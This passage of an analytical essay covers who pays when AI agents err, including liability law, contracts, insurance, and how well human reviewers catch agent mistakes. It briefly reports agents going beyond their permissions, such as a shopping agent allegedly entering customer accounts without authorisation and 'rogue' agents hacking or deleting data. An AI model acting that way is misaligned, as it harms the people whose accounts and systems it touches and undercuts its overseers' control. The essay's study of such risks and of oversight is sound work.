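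Suppose the agent is 91% reliable. The firm earns an average of $720 per task with the agent and $710 with the human, so it delegates. When everyone's losses are counted, the agent's work is worth −$900 per task and the human's is worth $170. On average, delegating gains the firm $10 per task and leaves other people $1,080 worse off.

This assumes that the firm escapes the same share of the loss whether a human or an agent makes the mistake. In practice, employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. If a firm paid in full for a human's mistakes but for only a tenth of an agent's, it would delegate to any agent that succeeded more than about 73% of the time. A gap in the law that applies only to agents therefore distorts the choice to delegate much more than one that applies to humans too.

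### Negligence, strict liability and firms that can't pay

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court considers reasonable. Both rules can make a firm careful if it has enough money to pay for the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes what happens when it doesn't have enough.

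Let c be the cost of care, f(c) the chance of harm at that level of care, and L the size of the harm. The best level of care minimises

c + f(c) × L

A firm can't pay more than its assets, y. If y is less than the loss, L, strict liability leads the firm to minimise c + f(c) × y instead of c + f(c) × L, where c is its spending on care and f(c) is the probability of the loss. It therefore takes too little care. Under negligence, the firm can also choose to take due care and owe nothing.

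Suppose a firm uses an agent for work in which a failure would cost outsiders $1 million. Without checks, the chance of a failure over a year is 10%. Basic checks cost $10,000 and reduce it to 4%, while thorough checks cost $30,000 and reduce it to 1%. The expected harm plus the cost of checks is $100,000 with no checks, $50,000 with basic checks and $40,000 with thorough checks. Thorough checks are best because they have the lowest total, and the court treats them as due care. The table shows which checks the firm would choose.

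| Firm's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Thorough | Thorough |
| $600,000 | Basic | Thorough |
| $200,000 | Basic | Basic |
| $100,000 | None | None |

In the second row, basic checks cost the firm $34,000 under strict liability and thorough checks cost $36,000, including the risk to its assets. Under negligence, thorough checks cost $30,000 because they remove the risk of having to pay. The firm chooses thorough checks once it has $500,000 in assets under negligence, but only once it has about $667,000 under strict liability.

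Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets. When care costs money, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability. Deducting the cost of the checks from the firm's assets doesn't change any of the rows above, so the ranking probably depends on the details of the case.

A negligence rule also lets careful firms delegate too much. Even with thorough checks, the agent causes an average of $10,000 of harm a year, and a firm that took due care pays none of it. If delegation saves the firm $35,000 a year before the $30,000 cost of the checks, the firm gains $5,000, but society as a whole loses $5,000. Strict liability would stop a firm that could pay from doing this. Parties that can't pay will still take on harmful activities too often, as Shavell (2005) shows in a later model, because their expected liability is less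 than the harm they expect to cause.

### Developer, deployer or user

An agent's developer can help prevent mistakes by training a more reliable model, the firm that deploys it by limiting its permissions and checking its work, and the person using it by giving clear instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. The book argues that current law handles this poorly for agents, because the person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

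If the developer paid for every loss, the deployer would have less reason to check the agent's work. In the worked example, the $40 check on a 95% reliable agent prevents an average of $900 in losses per task, but a deployer that owed nothing would save $40 by skipping it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues in a model bill on product liability that developers are best placed to prevent harm because they control the design, training data and test results. That seems right for flaws in the model, but the deployer decides whether the agent can delete a database.

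Making the deployer pay for failures works well if the deployer can judge how reliable the agent is. An improvement from 95% to 97% reliability is worth $420 per unchecked task, so an informed deployer would pay up to that much more for it, which gives the developer a reason to make it. But a deployer would need about 100 trials without a failure to be confident that an agent is at least 97% reliable, and many won't run them. Developer liability is therefore most useful where deployers can't judge reliability, or where failures harm people other than the deployer.

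In theory, a negligence rule can make all three parties careful, since each escapes liability only by taking due care. But the harm must have been foreseeable, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this makes negligence hard to apply to the users of agents. The paper predicts that this difficulty will shrink as the risks become better known, including the risk that agents perform tasks unreliably. OpenAI's own figures already show that its agents fail on more than half of delegated tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A firm that delegates such a task without checking the work would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

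*Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that start other agents to do parts of a job. It argues that if the developer's design keeps the user from seeing what those other agents do, the user's failure to step in shouldn't excuse the developer. If the user gives a malicious instruction, the blame may shift to the user, though a developer that made misuse easy could still share it.

Harm can also occur when everybody has been careful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) concludes that the law will need the option of holding AI agents accountable, alongside or instead of the people behind them. On Shavell's analysis, this would accomplish little unless the agent had money to lose, because a defendant with no assets takes no care under either rule. Someone would have to give the agent assets or insurance, and the law could hold that person liable instead.

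### A cheap part and an expensive loss

Weak links complicate liability because the loss can be thousands of times the price of the part that failed. In the worked example, a $10 agent can cause a $20,000 loss. If the agent is 95% reliable, a supplier that paid for every such loss would have to add $1,000 to its price.

English judges faced this problem in *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A broken crankshaft had stopped a mill in Gloucester, and its owners paid a carrier £2 4s to take the shaft to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle longer. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits. Under its rule, someone who breaks a contract owes the losses that follow naturally from the breach, or that both sides could reasonably have expected when they made the contract. Many mills would have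 had a spare shaft, and the court found that the carrier had no notice that this one had none.

The rule has an economic justification, though it can look harsh on the mill. Suppose 99 customers in 100 would lose $100 if an agent failed, and one would lose $1 million. If the agent is 95% reliable, a supplier that had to cover every loss and charged everyone the same price would have to add about $505 to the price of each task. That would drive away the 99 customers whose expected loss is $5. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) defend the Hadley rule as a way of making customers with unusual stakes reveal them. The supplier can then charge those customers more or take more care with their work.

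Agents complicate this, because a customer's instructions often reveal the stakes. If an agent reads that a payroll must go out by noon, it's unclear whether its developer should count as having known about the deadline. Most developers avoid the question by limiting their liability in their contracts. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both capped total liability, with exceptions, at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Both companies promised to defend customers against some copyright claims, but neither promised to cover losses caused by wrong answers.

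A firm that delegates 1,000 tasks a year at $10 each pays $10,000, so under such a cap it could recover at most half of the loss from one failure. A 95% reliable agent would fail about 50 times a year and cause $1 million in losses, and the firm could recover at most 1% of that. After the first failure, the developer would owe nothing more under the contract, although it could still lose the customer. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

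A liability cap is reasonable where the customer knows the stakes and can check the work. But a contract between a developer and a deployer can't settle what either owes to an outsider who is harmed. The Future of Life Institute asserts in its model bill on product liability that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to the firms that deploy their models. Another of its model bills (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models and void any contract that makes someone else cover it.

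### The law in December 2026

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about an AI system's mistake, the airline's chatbot told a man travelling after his grandmother's death that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and because the loss was only about the size of a fare discount, it doesn't settle how much a deployer owes when a small error ruins something much larger.

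A California law, AB 316, has barred the airline's argument since 1 January 2026. No one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that they didn't cause it, or that others share the fault. The law doesn't create strict liability, so the victim still needs another ground for the claim, such as negligence.

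Much about who is liable for an agent's actions remains unsettled in the United States as a whole. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". The administration prefers this to new rules, but existing law may not make creators liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, thinks there might be nobody legally responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, few precedents establish how careful AI companies have to be or how to divide responsibility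 between a developer and a deployer.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, as reported by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc describes the developers' duty as putting reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which resembles negligence. The day before, at a Senate hearing, Hawley's call for new rules had put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes.
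- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, so this is close to strict liability.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as reported by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

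None of these is law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could exceed, so California's rule would probably survive it. If an agent gets a firm's own tax return wrong, the firm is a customer rather than a third party, so it would probably still depend on its contract.

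The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can presume some of the required elements when the technology makes them too difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

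But the directive doesn't cover most of the losses that matter for delegated office work. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim for the cost of recovering them. If it files a company's tax return wrongly, the company has no claim under the directive, and neither does an individual whose only loss is a fine. The directive also excludes harm that an agent causes during the developer's own tests, because the agent isn't on the market yet.

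The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims prove fault in claims under national law, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Recent incidents with agents, some during testing, have revived calls for a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours a renewed European approach. Until a replacement is adopted, victims with financial losses must rely on contracts and national fault rules, which often restrict claims for purely financial harm.

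Other recent court cases concern agents or automated decisions but not the failure of a delegated step. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user, claiming that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. In *Mobley v Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent, in the legal sense of someone acting for another, because employers had delegated part of hiring to it. This matters for AI agents because it extends potential liability beyond the company that deploys a system to the one that supplies it. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants.

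### How insurers respond

Insurance lets a firm replace an uncertain liability with a known cost, but some insurers are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI losses.

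New policies cover some of what the exclusions remove. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it. Losses from a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might be covered. Losses from an agent that kept failing at its expected rate of 5% presumably would not, so the firm using the agent would still bear the ordinary failures on which the reliability bar is based. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with tests against its own standard, AIUC-1.

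Insurers need such tests because the price of coverage depends heavily on reliability. If a failure causes a $20,000 loss, claims average $1,000 per task for an agent that is 95% reliable and $200 for one that is 99% reliable. A cautious insurer might assume the highest failure rate that is plausible given the evidence. That rate is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure, or $2,000 per task, and about 1% after 300, or $200 per task. A firm that can document its agent's record could therefore save far more in premiums than the tests cost.

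Failures that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss. The insurer expects to pay $2 million, and if the failures are independent, it will nearly always pay between $1.4 million and $2.6 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing 99% of the time and $200 million otherwise. The average payout is the same, but few insurers would cover the second risk for the same premium. This risk is not just theoretical, because shared errors already weaken panels of AI judges.

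Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Firms would then take account of the harm when deciding whether to delegate, but they would be more careful only if insurers could observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to take care, and victims could suffer more accidents than before. An insurer can fairly easily verify that an agent has no permission to delete files, but will find it much harder to tell whether an employee really reads the agent's work before approving it.

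### Does strict liability deter useful delegation?

Strict liability doesn't have to block useful delegation. If a firm pays the full $20,000 whether a human or an agent makes the mistake, it will require an agent to be at least 96.1% reliable. That bar rules out only agents that would do worse than the human once everyone's losses are counted. Even if the developer paid for every failure and added the expected cost to its price, a 99% reliable agent would cost about $210 per task, compared with $200 for a human who also causes an average of $600 in losses.

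The law distorts the firm's choice when it is stricter with agents than with people. Suppose the firm must pay for every mistake an agent makes but for only half of the human's mistakes, because the other half involve no negligence. The human's work is then worth $470 to the firm, and the agent must succeed 97.5% of the time to compete. The firm would reject an agent that was as reliable as the human and cost $190 less. The CLAIM Act and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill could have this effect, since both single out AI developers.

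A firm may also receive only part of the benefit of its work. If it bore the whole loss but received only $500 of the $1,000 that a correct output is worth, it would lose $125 per task by using a 97% reliable agent, even though each task is worth $360 to everyone together. This is an argument for helping firms that do research or other work with wide benefits. But reducing their liability is a poor way to help, because the firms with the least reliable agents gain the most.

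When a firm bears only a tenth of a $20,000 loss, other people in effect subsidise each task by $180 if the firm's agent is 99% reliable, $900 at 95% and $1,800 at 90%. These subsidies are large for an agent that costs $10, and they are largest for the least reliable agents. When the harm falls on outsiders, the subsidy seems a more serious problem than the loss of useful delegation that strict liability might deter, provided that the same rule covers work done by people. The case for overriding contracts with customers who know the stakes is weaker, because they can check the agent's work and negotiate terms, while outsiders can't.

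Neither rule is enough when the harm is larger than anyone's assets. A small developer whose model could help cause a billion-dollar loss risks only what it owns, however the law assigns blame. Shavell suggests several remedies, including safety regulation, minimum asset requirements and criminal penalties, but each has a drawback. A minimum asset requirement, for example, would exclude a small firm that could pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst case. Safety regulation avoids that problem, but it works only as well as the regulator understands the technology. Firms that comply also still don't pay for the harm that remains.

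## Does imperfect reliability keep people in oversight?

When an agent's mistakes are expensive, a firm has a strong reason to employ someone to catch them. In the worked example, where a wrong output costs $20,000, the $40 check adds $868 per task to the value of a 95% reliable agent's work, about five times what a person earns the firm by doing the task alone. People can therefore be worth more to a firm as reviewers than they were doing the job themselves.

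Customers also want reviewers. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that agents often reduce the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it. A customer who can't easily check an output may prefer a supplier that does the whole job and takes responsibility for it. Regulators also require human oversight for some uses of AI.

But review takes time, and agents keep getting faster. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per output can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If a firm has one reviewer and its agents finish 480 outputs a day, it must hire nine more reviewers, cut each review to one minute, or leave 90% of the outputs unchecked.

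### When checking costs more than a firm will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's limited capacity to check what agents do will hold back growth more than any shortage of machine intelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) In their model a task is safe to automate only if it meets two conditions. Running the agent must cost less than a human's wage, w, and checking the result must cost less than B, the most the firm will pay for a check. The two costs are

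cost of automating = i / K

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here i is the task's difficulty for a machine, K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, t is the time until the true outcome is known, and S is the reviewer's experience. As K grows, automation gets cheaper without limit. Checking gets cheaper only if people gain experience or find out sooner whether the work was right. The two conditions divide all tasks into four zones.

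| | Check costs less than B | Check costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a human | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Agent costs more than a human | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Firms may still use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because they get the savings while other people bear much of the harm. In the worked example, suppose a proper review needs an expert and costs $400, and the firm bears only 30% of the $20,000 loss from a mistake. The agent is 95% reliable and the human is 97% reliable.

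| Arrangement | Worth to the firm per task | Worth when everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without review | $640 | −$60 |
| Human without review | $590 | $170 |
| Agent with a $400 review | $537 | $448 |

The firm chooses the arrangement that is worst for everyone combined. It would pay for the review only if it bore at least 42% of the loss. Catalini and colleagues therefore want stricter liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms willing to spend more on checks. They expect expert reviewers to work mainly in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm itself. Even there, they think reviewers will have to check samples rather than every output, because the number of outputs will grow much faster than the number of experts.

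Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink. In their model, people gain experience by doing tasks or practising them in simulations, and lose a fixed share of it each year. If agents take over 80% of the hours people spend on the work, and nobody adds practice, experience eventually falls by 80% and each check costs five times as much at the same wage. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the claim that people will get less experience on the job, but it doesn't show that expertise has declined.

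### How well the assumptions hold up

The model's least plausible assumption is that unchecked work adds nothing to output. In the worked example, a 99% reliable agent is worth $780 per task without a check, even when a mistake costs $20,000. The model has a separate term for how far agents follow human intent, so well-behaved agents do less harm, but their unchecked work still produces nothing of value. A firm's budget for checking should also depend on how often the agent fails, so skipping an expensive check on a very reliable agent is not necessarily a failure of oversight.

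The formula for the cost of checking also multiplies the expert's wage by the delay before the outcome is known. At $100 an hour, a five-year delay and an experience level of 10, a check would cost $438,000, even if the decision concerned a $10,000 investment. Catalini and colleagues defend including the delay because the reviewer is responsible for a hidden mistake during that period. But the cost of that responsibility depends on the likelihood and size of the loss, and little on the reviewer's hourly wage.

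Human checking is a bottleneck partly by definition. When someone turns a check into an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as ordinary execution, so only the checks that still need people count as verification, and those naturally look hard to speed up. A firm, however, cares whether software can take over enough checking to relieve its reviewers. *Redrawing the AI Map* predicts that expensive verification will matter less as evaluation tools improve, if it is expensive only because nobody has invested in such tools. AI code reviewers have recently improved quickly, which suggests that some software checking has been expensive for this reason.

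Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two share blind spots. Shared errors are a real problem in panels of AI judges, but Catalini and colleagues simply assume a large penalty for them in their model. An AI reviewer that catches 72% of bugs is useful to a firm that would otherwise catch none. It does harm if a firm assumes it catches everything and dismisses the human reviewers who would have found the rest.

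The paper gives a good reason to expect firms to check too little when others bear the losses, but it doesn't show that unchecked agents will fill the economy with worthless output. It also assumes that a check works once a firm has paid for it, which research on human attention makes doubtful.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of factories and aircraft automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people find it hard to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong, and they lose the skills they need in an emergency because they no longer practise them. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

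Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured the first problem in 2005, in an experiment that resembled baggage screening. When half the images contained a target, people missed about 7% of targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%. If people checking an agent's outputs behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of its errors when errors were rare.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs the reviewer misses | Share of all outputs that are wrong and get through |
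|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The agent makes 50 times fewer mistakes, but only about 12 times fewer get past the reviewer. At $20,000 per mistake, the average remaining loss falls from $700 per task to $60, rather than to the $14 it would have reached if the reviewer had stayed as alert. The $40 check is still worthwhile because it prevents about $141 in losses per task, but it prevents less than a firm would expect from testing its reviewers on a batch full of errors.

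Reviewers' inattention can cancel out a small improvement in reliability, though not one as large as this one. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 25% to 15%. If the share of errors that reviewers miss rises by more than two-thirds, for example from 20% to 35%, more errors get through than before.

Detection may be even worse for very rare mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent can fail in many rare ways, so a reviewer who is good at catching its usual mistakes could still miss an unusual one.

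Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have found it in radiologists and airport security officers, who often look for rare targets. Breast cancer, for example, has about 115 cases per 100,000 people in Australia. Mind wandering seems to be a large part of the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Some misses may also come from a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly.

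Remedies have had limited success, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when they mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. This also caused more false alarms. A firm could do the same by regularly giving reviewers a batch of outputs with many known mistakes and telling them which ones they missed.

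Unlike someone scanning an image, a person reviewing a contract or a tax return can follow a checklist, trace figures to their source and take breaks, which should help them catch errors. So the 30% is a poor estimate of what an accountant would miss. But accountants' minds wander too, and a firm should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as its agents improve, unless it has measured otherwise.

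### Better agents can make people try less

Reviewers may also decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls shallow review a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote, even for someone who means to be careful. Suppose an employee would bear only $1,000 of a $20,000 loss but the full $40 cost of a check. The employee would stop checking once the agent is about 97.4% reliable, while the firm would want checks until the agent reaches 99.8%.

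*Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds that a small improvement in the AI can switch a worker from checked to unchecked delegation. If the agent in this example improves from 97% to 98%, the employee stops checking. The share of outputs with uncaught mistakes then rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2%.

The best-known experiment on this question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested the applicants' maths, so he could score each decision. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three AI tools, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the results cover the other 32.

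| AI tool | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Almost always correct | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool clearly spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool. Their rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, the 75% group did better, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better tool, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

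Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead from the same results that the firm would have done better without the recruiters' changes. The 85% tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters who could overrule it were right only 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions gave the better tool warmer praise and described it as making fewer mistakes, which may have affected how hard people worked.

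That criticism separates two ways oversight can fail. Incentives or more interesting work may help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but they won't help one who pays attention and still judges less accurately than the agent. Such a reviewer needs better evidence, such as a test result or a source document, or should leave the agent's answer alone.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows theoretically that a more capable AI can reduce output if it is no more reliable. People put in less effort because the AI usually does so much, and then have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails.

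A simple version, which is not from the paper, shows the mechanism. Let output be x − x²/2, where x is the worker's effort plus a, the help that the AI gives when it works. The AI fails 10% of the time and then gives no help. Each unit of effort costs the worker 0.2, and the worker must choose how much to make before knowing whether the AI will fail. The best choice and the expected output are

effort = 0.8 − 0.9a

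expected output = 0.48 − 0.045a²

As a rises from zero to 0.8, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and expected output falls by 6%. The worker is still better off, because the saved effort is worth more than the lost output. That may be a good trade in ordinary work, but when a failure harms other people, they gain nothing from the worker's saved effort.

Putting in less effort can also leave people less skilled later. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, reading and debugging code. Developers who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions themselves kept their skills, which suggests the loss is avoidable.

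### How people supervise agents in practice

Field data show that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, but not how many mistakes they catch. In Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

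Experienced users seem to move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention, but it works only if they notice problems in time. They may also interrupt more just because they give the agent harder work. OpenAI's reports on long research tasks also show that people still intervene often, at least when the agents fail often.

A count of human approvals is even weaker evidence of oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that firms report producing large amounts of code with a human approval step still in place, but that this doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code or whether they ever changed the outcome. To find out, a firm should record how often reviewers reject outputs and how many mistakes are found later.

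### Removing supervision in stages

Utah is reducing human review of an AI prescriber in stages. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a pilot that began on 5 October lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe for new acne patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

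If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a mistake, it is below 0.6%. Those limits assume that the physician catches every mistake. If the physician catches only 70%, the limits must be divided by 0.7, which raises them to about 4.3% and 0.9%. These limits are probably good enough for acne cream, but far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

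The weekly sample serves a different purpose from the earlier reviews. It gives little protection to individual patients, but it can quickly reveal that the system has become much worse. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and gets 1% of prescriptions wrong, and a physician checks 20 of them. The sample would include a mistake about one week in five, so roughly ten patients would receive a wrong prescription before the physician saw a mistake. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, the physician would have an 88% chance of seeing a mistake in the first week.

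The reported stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated. It would be safer to make them depend on its mistakes as well, and to start again from full approval after a major software change.

Waymo has gone further by removing the driver, so nobody in the car can correct a mistake. It has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is strong evidence that removing the driver was reasonable on the roads where it has driven most. Putting a person back behind the wheel might improve safety less than one would hope, since someone who watches a car drive well for months is in the position Bainbridge described. Dell'Acqua uses the same example and cites an American investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, some of them fatal.

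California's decision in November to withdraw Waymo's freeway permission shows why some supervision has to remain outside the car. The state restricted only the type of road where the problem occurred, and Waymo itself then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

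Recalls make sense for agents because every copy runs the same software. One fault can affect the whole fleet, but engineers can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a bad habit shared by thousands of human drivers.

Both cases suggest giving an agent independence one type of work at a time. Utah limits the kinds of treatment, and California now limits the kinds of road. Utah has far fewer cases to learn from than Waymo, so it depends more on keeping the possible harm small. Waymo's mistakes can do much more harm. Neither case requires a person to review every decision forever, but somebody must keep collecting evidence and have the power to withdraw permission.

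### Can the law require effective oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

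None of this applies yet. The main duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

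Much delegated office work will remain outside Article 14 even then. For example, an agent that prepares a company's own tax return is unlikely to count as high-risk, even if its mistakes are expensive for the company. Whether a person checks such work will depend on who bears the loss and what customers demand.

Where the duty applies, it should prevent some bad designs, such as a system that nobody can stop or whose output nobody can interpret, but it is less likely to ensure that people catch mistakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did a kind of work that the Act treats as high-risk. They could overrule the AI and knew roughly how often it was wrong, yet those with the 85% tool did worse than the tool alone. A company could meet the same conditions and keep a person in charge of every decision without benefiting from that person's oversight.

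For most uses, Article 14 sets no minimum time per review and no share of mistakes that a reviewer must catch. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check doubles the time spent on review, and it adds little if the same close resemblance fools both people.

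Regulators could make the duty more effective by asking companies for evidence that their reviewers catch mistakes. A company could mix known mistakes into its reviewers' normal work and report how many they found. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, so they may not make reviewers more alert. But the company would still learn whether a reviewer catches 90% of an agent's mistakes or 30%, which it needs to know before it relies on review to make an unreliable agent safe to use.
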